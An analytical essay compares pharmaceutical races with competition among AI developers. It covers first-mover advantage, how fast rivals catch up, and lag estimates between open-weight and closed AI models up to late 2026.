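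Withholding an AI system from rivals only slows them if they can't get something similar elsewhere. When several companies have systems of about the same quality, one that refuses to sell loses revenue and hardly slows the others, which can use their own systems or buy from a third firm. A company that is well ahead has more to gain by keeping its system private. AI developers may therefore keep selling their tools while the race is close, and the leader may stop once it pulls away, when withholding would slow the others most. A past record of selling to everyone would then be a poor guide to what the leader does next.

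Keeping tools private has disadvantages too. Intel relied heavily on its own design software, and when it tried to attract outside foundry customers, it had to support the standard tools they already used. Commercial software also improves as thousands of customers find its faults. An AI company that uses a system only internally gives up customers' bug reports as well as their money, although thousands of automated researchers might find many of the faults.

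The leader may do better to delay selling its research systems than to refuse to sell them. If it uses each new system for three months before selling it, and automation lets it build a new one every two months, it will have replaced each system by the time rivals can buy it.

Governments, rather than vendors, may decide who can buy chip design software. In late May 2025 the United States told the main vendors to stop selling to China without a licence, although they wanted to keep selling. It lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade deal.

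## What coming first is worth in drug races

A chip maker can usually sell a new product soon after its engineers get it working, but a drug company has to wait for years while its rivals can watch its progress. Work normally starts with a target, often a protein that plays a part in a disease, and a search for a molecule that acts on it. The company then tests its best molecules in the laboratory and on animals, which takes one to six years according to the Mercatus Center. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I checks safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II is normally the first real test of whether the drug works, and phase III repeats the test on hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then decide whether the company can sell the drug. The whole process takes 10 to 15 years on average, according to *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi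 and Paquette, 2004). Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

The first approved drug that treats a disease in a new way is called "first in class". Later drugs that work the same way are called follow-on drugs, or "me-too" drugs by their critics. Companies can make them because a drug patent normally covers a molecule and its close relatives, not the idea of acting on a particular target. In 1977 Squibb patented captopril, which lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme called ACE. Two decades later doctors could choose from at least twelve ACE inhibitors, the economist Iain Cockburn notes in *Risk and Return* (1999), a book from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

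The first company therefore has two leads of very different lengths. It is the only seller of its molecule for about 11 or 12 years after approval, until the patent runs out and cheap copies arrive. Its lead on the idea behind the drug ends sooner, when another company gets a different molecule through trials. The second lead is the better comparison for AI, where rivals mostly copy ideas and rarely have to worry about patents.

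### Do drug companies react to their rivals?

Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested whether real drug companies behave like the two imaginary ones that economics textbooks often use to explain patent races. Ten companies, five American and five European, gave them confidential records covering about 20 years and a quarter of the world's drug research. The records showed spending on individual lines of research, such as ACE inhibitors.

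Cockburn compares the theory to a gold rush, in which everyone hurries to the place where somebody has found gold, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research worked that way, companies' spending on a line of research would rise and fall together, and one company's success would hurt the others' chances.

*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) found that the best predictor of a drug company's research spending was what it had spent the year before. Its rivals' spending made almost no difference. The study allowed for scientific news that might raise every company's spending at once, partly by tracking the 100 most cited life science papers of each year. It also found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents per research dollar, was about 2% more productive itself. Cockburn and Henderson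 took this as evidence of extensive spillovers between companies and concluded that the more extreme winner-take-all models describe the industry poorly.

Cockburn cautions against reading too much into the companies' lack of reaction to a leader's spending. Companies that had already given up, as followers do in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, wouldn't react either. The data cover the discovery of molecules but not the trials. Drug laboratories also change their budgets slowly, because they can't easily turn heart specialists into cancer specialists. An AI company can move computing power between projects in days, so it could react to a rival much faster than a drug company could.

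Drug companies react when a competitor's drug fails. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,637 phase II projects that began between 1997 and 2014, and examined companies' decisions in the six months after a competitor dropped a drug. If the failed drug aimed at the same target in the same disease, a company became 109% more likely to end its own project. If it aimed at the same target in a different disease, the increase was 17%. If it treated the same disease in a different way, its failure made no difference on average, although in markets with few competitors it made companies more likely to continue.

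A competitor's failure leaves more customers for the remaining companies, so the first result means that companies cared more about what the failure taught them than about the extra customers. Krieger found no rise in cancellations before the news came out, which suggests that companies were reacting to the news rather than separately finding the same flaw in their own drugs at about the same time. By a rough estimate, learning from rivals' failures moved more than two billion dollars of research spending away from projects that would otherwise have continued. The chance to learn this way can also make a risky project more attractive, since a company with several rivals working on the same target may get an early warning from the failure of one of them.

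AI developers rarely announce that a training method has failed, so a trailing AI company probably learns less from its rivals' failures than a trailing drug company does.

### The shrinking head start

DiMasi and Paquette measured how long the first drug in a class was the only one on the market. They found 72 classes whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998, along with 235 follow-on drugs. The median wait for a second drug fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began between 1995 and 1998.

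A company can't develop a drug from scratch in 1.2 years, so the followers must have started long before the first drug succeeded. DiMasi and Paquette checked how far they had got by the day regulators approved the first drug in their class:

| Stage the follow-on drug had already begun | Classes from the 1960s | Classes from 1985–89 | Classes from 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests in people | 17% | 67% | 96% |
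| Phase II | 3% | 48% | 83% |
| Phase III | 3% | 39% | 67% |

The last column is based on only about 20 drugs, but the trend is large. Some follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the drug that eventually beat them to market. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, added patent filing dates and again concluded that follow-on drugs come from races rather than from imitating a proven success. The American drug industry's trade association paid for part of that work, and the conclusion suits an industry that critics accuse of wasting money on copies. Still, the approval dates are public, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies wait to see what sells.

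DiMasi and Paquette give several likely reasons for the change, including the faster spread of scientific knowledge, the growth of biotech firms and pressure to sell before generic copies arrive. When a university laboratory publishes a promising target, several companies can start on it at once. The one that finishes first may have been lucky in its trials, so finishing first is weak evidence that it is better at research. This also applies to AI companies that all start from the same published idea.

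The pioneer may not collect most of the benefit of its own work. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to similar molecules that came later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs.

DiMasi and Paquette included only classes that eventually had at least two drugs, so their figures on head starts leave out any first drug that was so good, or had so small a market, that nobody followed. The 1.2 years is how long followers took when there were any, and it doesn't measure how often there were none.

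### First or best?

A short head start could still be valuable if doctors got used to the first drug and stuck with it. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* analysed 492 drugs in 131 classes, launched between 1986 and 2012, and compared their sales ten years after each class began. The first drug had a market share about six percentage points higher than later ones, but it was the best seller in fewer than half of the classes. That could still reflect an advantage, because the average class had just under four drugs, so the first would be the best seller perhaps a quarter to a third of the time by chance.

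The advantage of coming first depended on the length of the lead and on the company. A lead of three years or more gave the first drug a sizable benefit, while a lead of a year or less gave it none. Large companies gained more than ten points from being first, but smaller ones ended up with less than an equal share of the market. Companies with experience in the same area of medicine gained nearly twice as much as those without.

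Schulze and Ringel of Boston Consulting Group compared being first with being best in a 2013 article. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* reports their results for 53 drugs in 15 classes. The ideal was a drug that was both first and clearly better than its rivals. A drug that was better but came second earned 12% less. A strong drug that came two to five years after the first achieved only 38% of the ideal value, and one that came more than five years after achieved about 17%. For a first drug of average quality, the account gives a loss of 8% in one place and 60% in another. The larger loss probably applies to drugs that were worse than average.

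Schulze and Ringel thought that being best had once been worth as much as being first, but no longer was. McKinsey also found that the first drug's advantage had grown, from five percentage points for launches before 2000 to ten for later ones. It grew even though head starts were getting shorter, which McKinsey attributed to me-too drugs becoming harder to sell. The value of a lead therefore depends on how buyers choose as well as on how long the lead is. AI customers can often switch models more easily than a doctor can switch the drug of a patient who is doing well.

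Coming second in a drug race is usually profitable. L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* gives benchmark market shares of 58% and 42% when two drugs compete, and 43%, 31% and 26% when three do. A company that expects 42% of a large market has good reason to finish its trials even if it knows it will lose the race, and the profit can pay for its next attempt. Most patent race models instead assume a single prize. If AI has a final prize that only one company can win, such as a decisive lead in superintelligence, followers will be less persistent than the drug evidence suggests.

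### Statins: the fifth drug wins

Three famous races show in detail how a leader loses its place, which averages don't show. They are famous partly because the leader was overtaken, so they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver needs to make it. Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, discovered the first one in 1973. Sankyo abandoned it in 1980 after signs that high doses caused tumours in dogs. Merck, which was testing a closely related molecule, heard rumours of the tumours and suspended its own trials, much as we would expect from Krieger's data. Merck resumed the trials after more safety tests, and US regulators approved its drug, Mevacor, in August 1987. Sankyo reached the American market second, in 1991, when its partner began selling another of its statins as Pravachol.

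Merck then paid for an expensive trial of 4,444 heart patients, which showed in 1994 that its second statin, Zocor, saved lives. Doctors who had doubted that lowering cholesterol did any good now had a reason to prescribe statins, including those of Merck's competitors.

The main beneficiary was Lipitor, which Warner-Lambert launched with Pfizer's help in early 1997. It was the fifth statin and came nine years after Mevacor. By Schulze and Ringel's averages, a strong drug arriving that late should have earned about a sixth of what it could have earned by coming first. But Lipitor lowered cholesterol more than its rivals did at the usual doses, and Pfizer had an enormous sales force to promote it to doctors. Lipitor's sales reached about $12.9 billion in 2006, while Zocor's peaked at around $5 billion.

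Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, couldn't turn that success into a lead in the next generation of cholesterol drugs. Its statin income could pay for more research but couldn't ensure that it chose the right target. Pfizer spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, and had to stop the main trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. The next big class, the PCSK9 inhibitors, came in 2015 from Amgen and from Regeneron and Sanofi, none of which had been a major statin maker.

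### Opdivo and Keytruda: a lead lost in one trial

Opdivo and Keytruda treat cancer by blocking PD-1, a protein that can stop immune cells from attacking a tumour. Bristol Myers Squibb's Opdivo entered human trials in 2006. Merck had acquired Keytruda in a merger and planned to sell the rights, but changed its mind after Bristol published striking results for a related drug in 2010. Merck first gave Keytruda to a patient in early 2011, more than four years after Opdivo's trials began.

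Merck closed nearly all of that gap before either drug was on sale in the United States. It kept enlarging its first trial until it had more than 1,200 patients, and used a new programme in which American regulators worked closely with companies on promising drugs. Opdivo won the world's first approval, in Japan in July 2014, but Merck's Keytruda was approved first in the United States, in September 2014, three months before Opdivo.

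Opdivo still sold better, because Bristol got it approved for lung cancer sooner and for more patients. It brought in $3.8 billion in 2016, compared with $1.4 billion for Keytruda. By then the companies were competing to make their drug the first treatment that newly diagnosed lung cancer patients receive. Merck tested Keytruda only on patients whose tumours had high levels of a protein called PD-L1, who were more likely to respond. Bristol tested Opdivo on a much broader group. Merck's trial succeeded in June 2016, and Bristol's failed two months later.

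Keytruda overtook Opdivo in 2018, and its lead kept growing. In 2024 its sales were $29.5 billion, three times Opdivo's. Merck had tested Keytruda on one cancer after another, and each approval brought in new patients and more money for further trials. In McKinsey's broader study, the first drug in a class had its largest advantage, a market share 13 points above an equal split, when its maker added new uses faster than later entrants did. In this race Merck added uses faster, though it had started behind. A lead can thus compound within a generation after a rival has taken it.

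Bristol and its Japanese partner, Ono, held unusual patents that covered the idea of treating cancer by blocking PD-1, as well as their own molecule. The patents earned them money but didn't keep Merck out of the market. In 2017 Merck settled the dispute for $625 million plus a share of future Keytruda sales, starting at 6.5%. On 2023 sales of $25 billion, that share came to about $1.6 billion.

### Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly

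The current race is for drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Lilly and Novo have leapfrogged each other in it for nearly two decades. Lilly and a partner began selling the first of these drugs, Byetta, in 2005 as a diabetes treatment injected twice a day. Novo's Victoza needed only one injection a day and overtook Byetta after 2010. Lilly's Trulicity, which came out in 2014, needed one a week and overtook Victoza. Novo's Ozempic, approved in 2017, was also weekly but worked better, and it overtook Trulicity.

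Novo then had a clear lead in obesity drugs. US regulators approved Wegovy, a higher dose of the drug in Ozempic, in June 2021. Lilly's Zepbound followed 29 months later. Its active ingredient, tirzepatide, which Lilly also sells for diabetes as Mounjaro, imitates a second hormone as well as GLP-1. In a head-to-head trial that Lilly paid for, patients lost 20.2% of their weight on tirzepatide and 13.7% on Wegovy. Novo had also failed to make enough Wegovy to meet demand, so it couldn't sign up every patient who wanted treatment while it had the market to itself.

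In 2024, sales of Novo's versions of the drug were still about $29 billion, compared with $16.5 billion for Lilly's. Two years later Lilly was far ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, sales of Lilly's Mounjaro alone reached $10.7 billion, up 65% from a year earlier, according to 金融界's *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026). AktienCheck's *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk* (2026) reports that three of Lilly's drugs were outselling Novo's entire range, and calls the contest decided "for now".

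The qualification is sensible because the two companies are already competing in pills. Novo's Wegovy pill launched in January 2026, before Lilly's pill, Foundayo. *Lilly climbs, Novo falls as obesity drug battle intensifies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that its sales disappointed investors in the second quarter. But in late November Novo was still beating Lilly in pills, while Lilly dominated injections and had the stronger set of drugs in development, according to *Eli-Lilly-Aktie gegen Novo-Nordisk-Aktie* (2026). Novo's chief executive, Mike Doustdar, rejects the idea that only one company can win. He argues that patients are only now discovering which kind of drug they prefer, as reported in *Obesity not a 'zero-sum game' as patients crave optionality, Novo CEO says* (Kansteiner, 2026). Doustdar has an interest in saying this because Novo is in second place, but the benchmark shares for two-drug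 markets support his view.

Competition is also pushing prices down. Lilly attributed its 39% revenue growth to a 53% rise in volume, partly offset by a 15% fall in prices, as quoted in Who Reports Today's *Eli Lilly (LLY) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). So even a company that is extending its lead in sales may have to pass some of its gains on to customers.

Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly had decades of experience with diabetes drugs before they developed drugs for obesity, and no newcomer has yet matched either company's sales. The lead has passed back and forth between these two incumbents. AI could go the same way, with the lead changing hands often among mostly the same companies.

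### Companies that automated early

Drug companies have already automated part of their research. In high-throughput screening, robots add thousands of molecules to tiny samples of a target and record which ones have an effect. In the 1980s a laboratory might have tested a few hundred molecules a week. By about 2000 the largest companies could test 100,000 a day.

The results were disappointing for years. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens for molecules that would act on bacterial targets, which produced five molecules worth developing further and no antibiotic. Munos (2009) examined about 1,200 drugs that US regulators had approved since 1950 and found that companies' output of new drugs had stayed essentially constant, despite every attempt to raise it. Spending rose sharply over the same period, and Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new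 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

Faster screening evidently didn't remove the main bottleneck. If a company picks the wrong target, testing a million molecules instead of a thousand gives it a better molecule that still doesn't treat the disease. But judging the method by its early results would have been a mistake. An analysis of drugs approved from 1999 to 2008 suggested that an older approach, which looks for useful effects in cells or animals without choosing a target first, had found more of the first-in-class small-molecule drugs than target-based research had. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and counted 113 first-in-class drugs of all kinds, 78 of which came from target-based research. Automated screening is only one tool in such research, so the count doesn't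 show how much it contributed.

These figures don't show whether the companies that automated screening first did better than the ones that waited. That would require comparing early and late adopters over the following 15 or 20 years, allowing for differences in size and skill, and there seems to be no such comparison. Circumstantial evidence points to a small advantage at most. The big companies bought similar robots within a few years of one another, often from the same suppliers, and none of them went on to do much better than the rest.

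Another change in research methods did help the companies that adopted it. From the late 1970s, some drug companies let their scientists publish and work closely with universities so that they could use new biology as it appeared. These companies had substantially higher research productivity, but the practice spread slowly. Rivals could buy robots, but to copy this practice they had to change whom they hired and how they rewarded scientists. If automated AI research depends on how a company organises its people, data and computing power around its models, a leader might keep its advantage for longer than the history of screening suggests.

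AI-led drug discovery is the more obvious precedent, but it is young. In early 2020 the British company Exscientia put what it described as the first AI-designed drug into a human trial. Its partner dropped the drug after that trial, and despite Exscientia's early start, a competitor, Recursion, took it over in 2024. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, which is about normal. With so few drugs, the phase II rate could easily change. It is plausible, though, that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at picking targets. In 2025 Insilico Medicine, which used AI for both, reported encouraging results from a 71-patient trial of a lung disease drug.

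AI tools for drug discovery have spread quickly. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, and at first kept the code private. By the end of November, two other groups had released comparable models. The published paper describing AlphaFold 3's method helped them. A company protecting its lead in AI research might not publish such a paper.

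### A slow clock that AI lacks

Trials take about the same time for every drug company, however good its laboratory is. Suppose trials and approval take eight years. The leader has automated its laboratory and needs six months to find a good molecule for a new target. Its rival starts work on the same target when the leader's first trial appears in a public register, and needs two years to find a molecule of its own, so its drug arrives two years after the leader's. While the rival is searching, the leader could find molecules for three or four more targets, but it would not yet know whether its first one worked.

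An AI company with the same advantage could test each new method within weeks or months and use it to look for the next one. After two years it might be four generations ahead. Large training runs and scarce computing power also slow AI companies down, but by less than eight years, and they slow the richest company least because it has the most computers. The short head starts in DiMasi and Paquette's data may therefore be due in large part to the trials, which give followers time to catch up. Every drug maker must also pass the same safety tests in trials, so none can get ahead by skipping them.

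Patents, by contrast, can make a drug company's lead last longer. Lipitor's makers were the only companies selling their molecule for nearly 15 years, and Pfizer's revenue from it collapsed when cheap generics arrived in late 2011. AI companies rely on secrecy instead, and the AlphaFold 3 case suggests that rivals can catch up within months once they know the method.

A successful drug brings its maker money and experience but, like a disk drive, can't help design its successor. Pfizer failed to lead in cholesterol drugs after Lipitor, which is good evidence that money alone doesn't secure a lead in the next generation. But it can't show whether a company would stay ahead if its product could also help develop the next one, as an AI that automates research could.

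## How quickly rivals catch up: diffusion lags in past technologies and in AI

Clinical trials give a drug maker's rivals years of warning, but in most industries rivals have to rely on gossip, suppliers and former employees. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 US firms for a 1985 study of how fast such information spreads. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process. Details of how a new product or process worked leaked out within about a year.

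A firm that knows about a rival's product may still be unable to make it. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost and time of copying 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms, in a study that Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, copying a product cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long, counting from the start of the copier's research until its version went on sale. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovating firms supplied estimates for those.

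These figures suggest a very short head start. Suppose a firm needs three years to bring a product to market. A rival that hears about the project after 12 months and needs 25 months to copy it launches one month after the original. If the rival hears after 18 months, it launches seven months after the original. These are best cases for the rival, because they assume it believes the news and starts at once. In practice, rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years.

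For about one in seven products, copying cost at least as much as developing the original. This was often because the innovator had know-how from making related products that patents don't disclose, not because the copy was better. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs but 7% for electronics and machinery, so AI companies' lack of patents may matter less than a comparison with drug makers suggests.

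Over the twentieth century, competitors came to enter new markets much sooner. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) measured the time from the launch of each of 46 major product innovations until competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

Widespread use takes longer. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to start using important new techniques. Technologies took even longer to cross borders. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

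The 45-year figure is of little use for judging a race between AI developers, because a company stays in the race if it can build a system like the leader's, however long farms and hospitals take to use one. But adoption inside the company does matter, because a developer that knows how its rival automates research may still need time to reorganise its own laboratory. Mansfield's findings are mildly encouraging for followers. Firms that were late to start using a technique tended to replace their old methods faster once they did. Firms that spent heavily on their own research were also quicker to adopt other people's technology, so a follower that cut its research and relied on leaks would probably adopt more slowly.

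### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag in AI by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open model and its release date is public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open model and the day the open model's developer published its weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

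By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it had reached 93 days by December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag has shown no clear trend since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was 95.

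The answer also depends on which model a researcher starts from. By the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite of four tests, open models didn't match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, well over a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both can be right, because Llama far outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 to 75.7, and nearly caught the newer closed models. Followers improve in jumps, so the measured lag is much longer just before a jump than just after it.

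In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That put it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. The lag is the time from those releases to October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

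Anthropic's researchers reached a similar figure by a different method. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders so that they could fix weaknesses first. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had "now arrived". GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so the match isn't exact, but the defenders' head start evidently lasted only months.

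AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that open-weight models' lag narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025 to the four to seven months that the institute measured in mid-2026.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers train on material resembling the public questions, deliberately or not. If so, an index that relies on public benchmarks understates the lag too.

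Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind. The longest tasks that closed models can manage have been doubling in length every 5.5 months, so the lag gives a capability gap of

$$2^{\,4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

The closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the open models can. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though copying alone wouldn't take them past the leader. Mozilla campaigns for open software and may favor a small estimate of the lag, but Epoch AI also estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January 2026.

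| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model in December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
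| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's level, so they understate the time needed to catch up if the leader has recently sped up. There are signs of this in Raschka's scores. Closed models reached Ergo's score of 323 in early June and Kimi's score of 337 in early September, a gain of about 14 points in 84 days if their scores closely matched those two. By early December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, another 31 points higher. At the earlier pace, a follower would need about six months to gain those 31 points, twice the three-month lag measured backwards. But a few releases are weak evidence of a trend, and a point near the top of the index may not represent as much progress as a point lower down.

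### First place changes hands

The leading company's closest rivals are other closed developers, and they are much less than three months apart. Epoch AI's dated scores for public models show first place going back and forth between OpenAI and Google for most of a year:

| Date | New leader on Epoch's general index | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
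| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

Anthropic did not hold first place during those months, but it reached the top by autumn. On October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart, its Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Five days later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its own index, though only selected users could try the model. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Within about three weeks, each of the three companies had therefore held or shared first place on some index.

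Several of these changes are smaller than the measurement error. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February by less than a point, while Epoch's uncertainty range for the model's score runs from 154 to 165. Staggered release dates also produce some leapfrogging, as they could in disk drives. Even so, a compounding lead is hard to find in these rankings. A company with such a lead should stay in front even between its own releases, and by November no company had done so for long.

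The rankings are more favourable to incumbents as a group. The same three companies keep overtaking one another, much as Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly do, while the open developers remain behind them. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says those developers are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, the price of doing it falls steeply, but by then the closed companies are selling models that can do newer, more valuable ones.

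### How the knowledge gets out

Published research used to take years to influence other firms. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the delay using firms' citations of one another's work, and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, and rivals can test the ideas the same week. The leading companies now publish less about their best methods. But when OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one, everyone learned that a model trained to work through problems at length could do much better. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 130 days with R1, then published a paper on the method.

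California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can change jobs freely. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In mid-2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for very high pay. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which reached a level on Epoch's index that Anthropic and OpenAI had first reached about two months earlier. Meta also spent heavily on data centres, so hiring alone doesn't explain its progress.

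Suppliers that serve several developers can also pass knowledge between them, perhaps unintentionally. A firm that prepares training data learns which skills each customer is trying to teach its models and how the customer wants the examples formatted. AI companies seem to take this risk seriously. After Meta bought 49% of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with the firm, and Google reportedly planned to leave too.

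A developer can distill a stronger model without an insider's help. It pays to send the model a large number of questions, then trains its own model on the good answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. In November, Reuters reported that one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

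The release dates make it unlikely that Kimi K3.1 Pro is simply a copy of Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Nobody outside a company can distil its model before getting access to it, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. That left little time to collect answers, train a large model on them, test it and release it, so much of the work had probably started earlier. The dates don't rule out distillation, because a developer could have used older models from Anthropic or anyone else.

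GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Mythos Preview would have been hard for Z.ai to distil because Anthropic restricted access to it. But OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April, and that model also scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Z.ai's results could therefore come from distillation, good research of its own, or both.

### How much there is to copy

If the leader's advantage comes mostly from its computing power, leaks matter less than people think. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested whether leading developers' advantage comes mostly from computing power or from a "secret sauce". Their data cover 809 language models, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) says were released between October 2022 and March 2025.

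The researchers split the differences in models' performance into four parts. The first comes from the computing power used in training. The second comes from techniques the whole industry shares, which should help every developer's newer models. The third is specific to the developer and helps its models whenever they come out, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Large developers tend to have both more chips and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) explains that the researchers divided the credit using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the explanation in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes.

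At the frontier, the computing power used for training explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Some developers used their computing power more efficiently than others, but Mertens and colleagues found that these advantages mattered more among models below the frontier.

Taken at face value, this favors rich followers over poor ones. A company without enough chips couldn't catch up even if it stole all of the leader's notes. Export controls on chips rest on similar reasoning.

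But the Chinese developers' progress is evidence against that view. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet a Chinese model was only three months behind in December. Followers can reach the same level of performance with much less computing power because methods have improved by the time they get there. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations in training and scored 148 in early 2026, while GPT-5 used about eleven times as many and had scored 150 six months earlier.

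Computing power could therefore explain most of who is ahead at any given time, while shared methods and copying explain how followers reach the leaders' earlier level so cheaply. The study's data end in March 2025, before AI was doing much of the research at the leading companies. Developers also rarely publish how much computing power they used. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and errors in such figures could change how much the study attributes to computing power.

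### What public comparisons miss

The main objection to all these lag measurements is that they compare only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before selling it, while the follower publishes its own as soon as it is ready, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six.

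If the leader always waited three months before releasing a model, outsiders could still see whether the follower was gaining. Comparing public models is most misleading when the leader starts to hold models back for longer, because its public lead would then seem to shrink while its private lead grew. As a small example, a ranking of public models in April 2026 would have left out Mythos Preview, which scored higher that month on Epoch's cybersecurity index than any model on public sale.

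Followers have private models too, so the true lag isn't always longer than the public one. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners about two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. But a company that is behind and needs customers has less reason to delay a release.

Outsiders have little evidence of how large private leads might be. Cunningham and colleagues list how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, and what share of technical advances AI produces, among the biggest unknowns in the debate. This kind of information could also help competitors, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that companies won't volunteer it.

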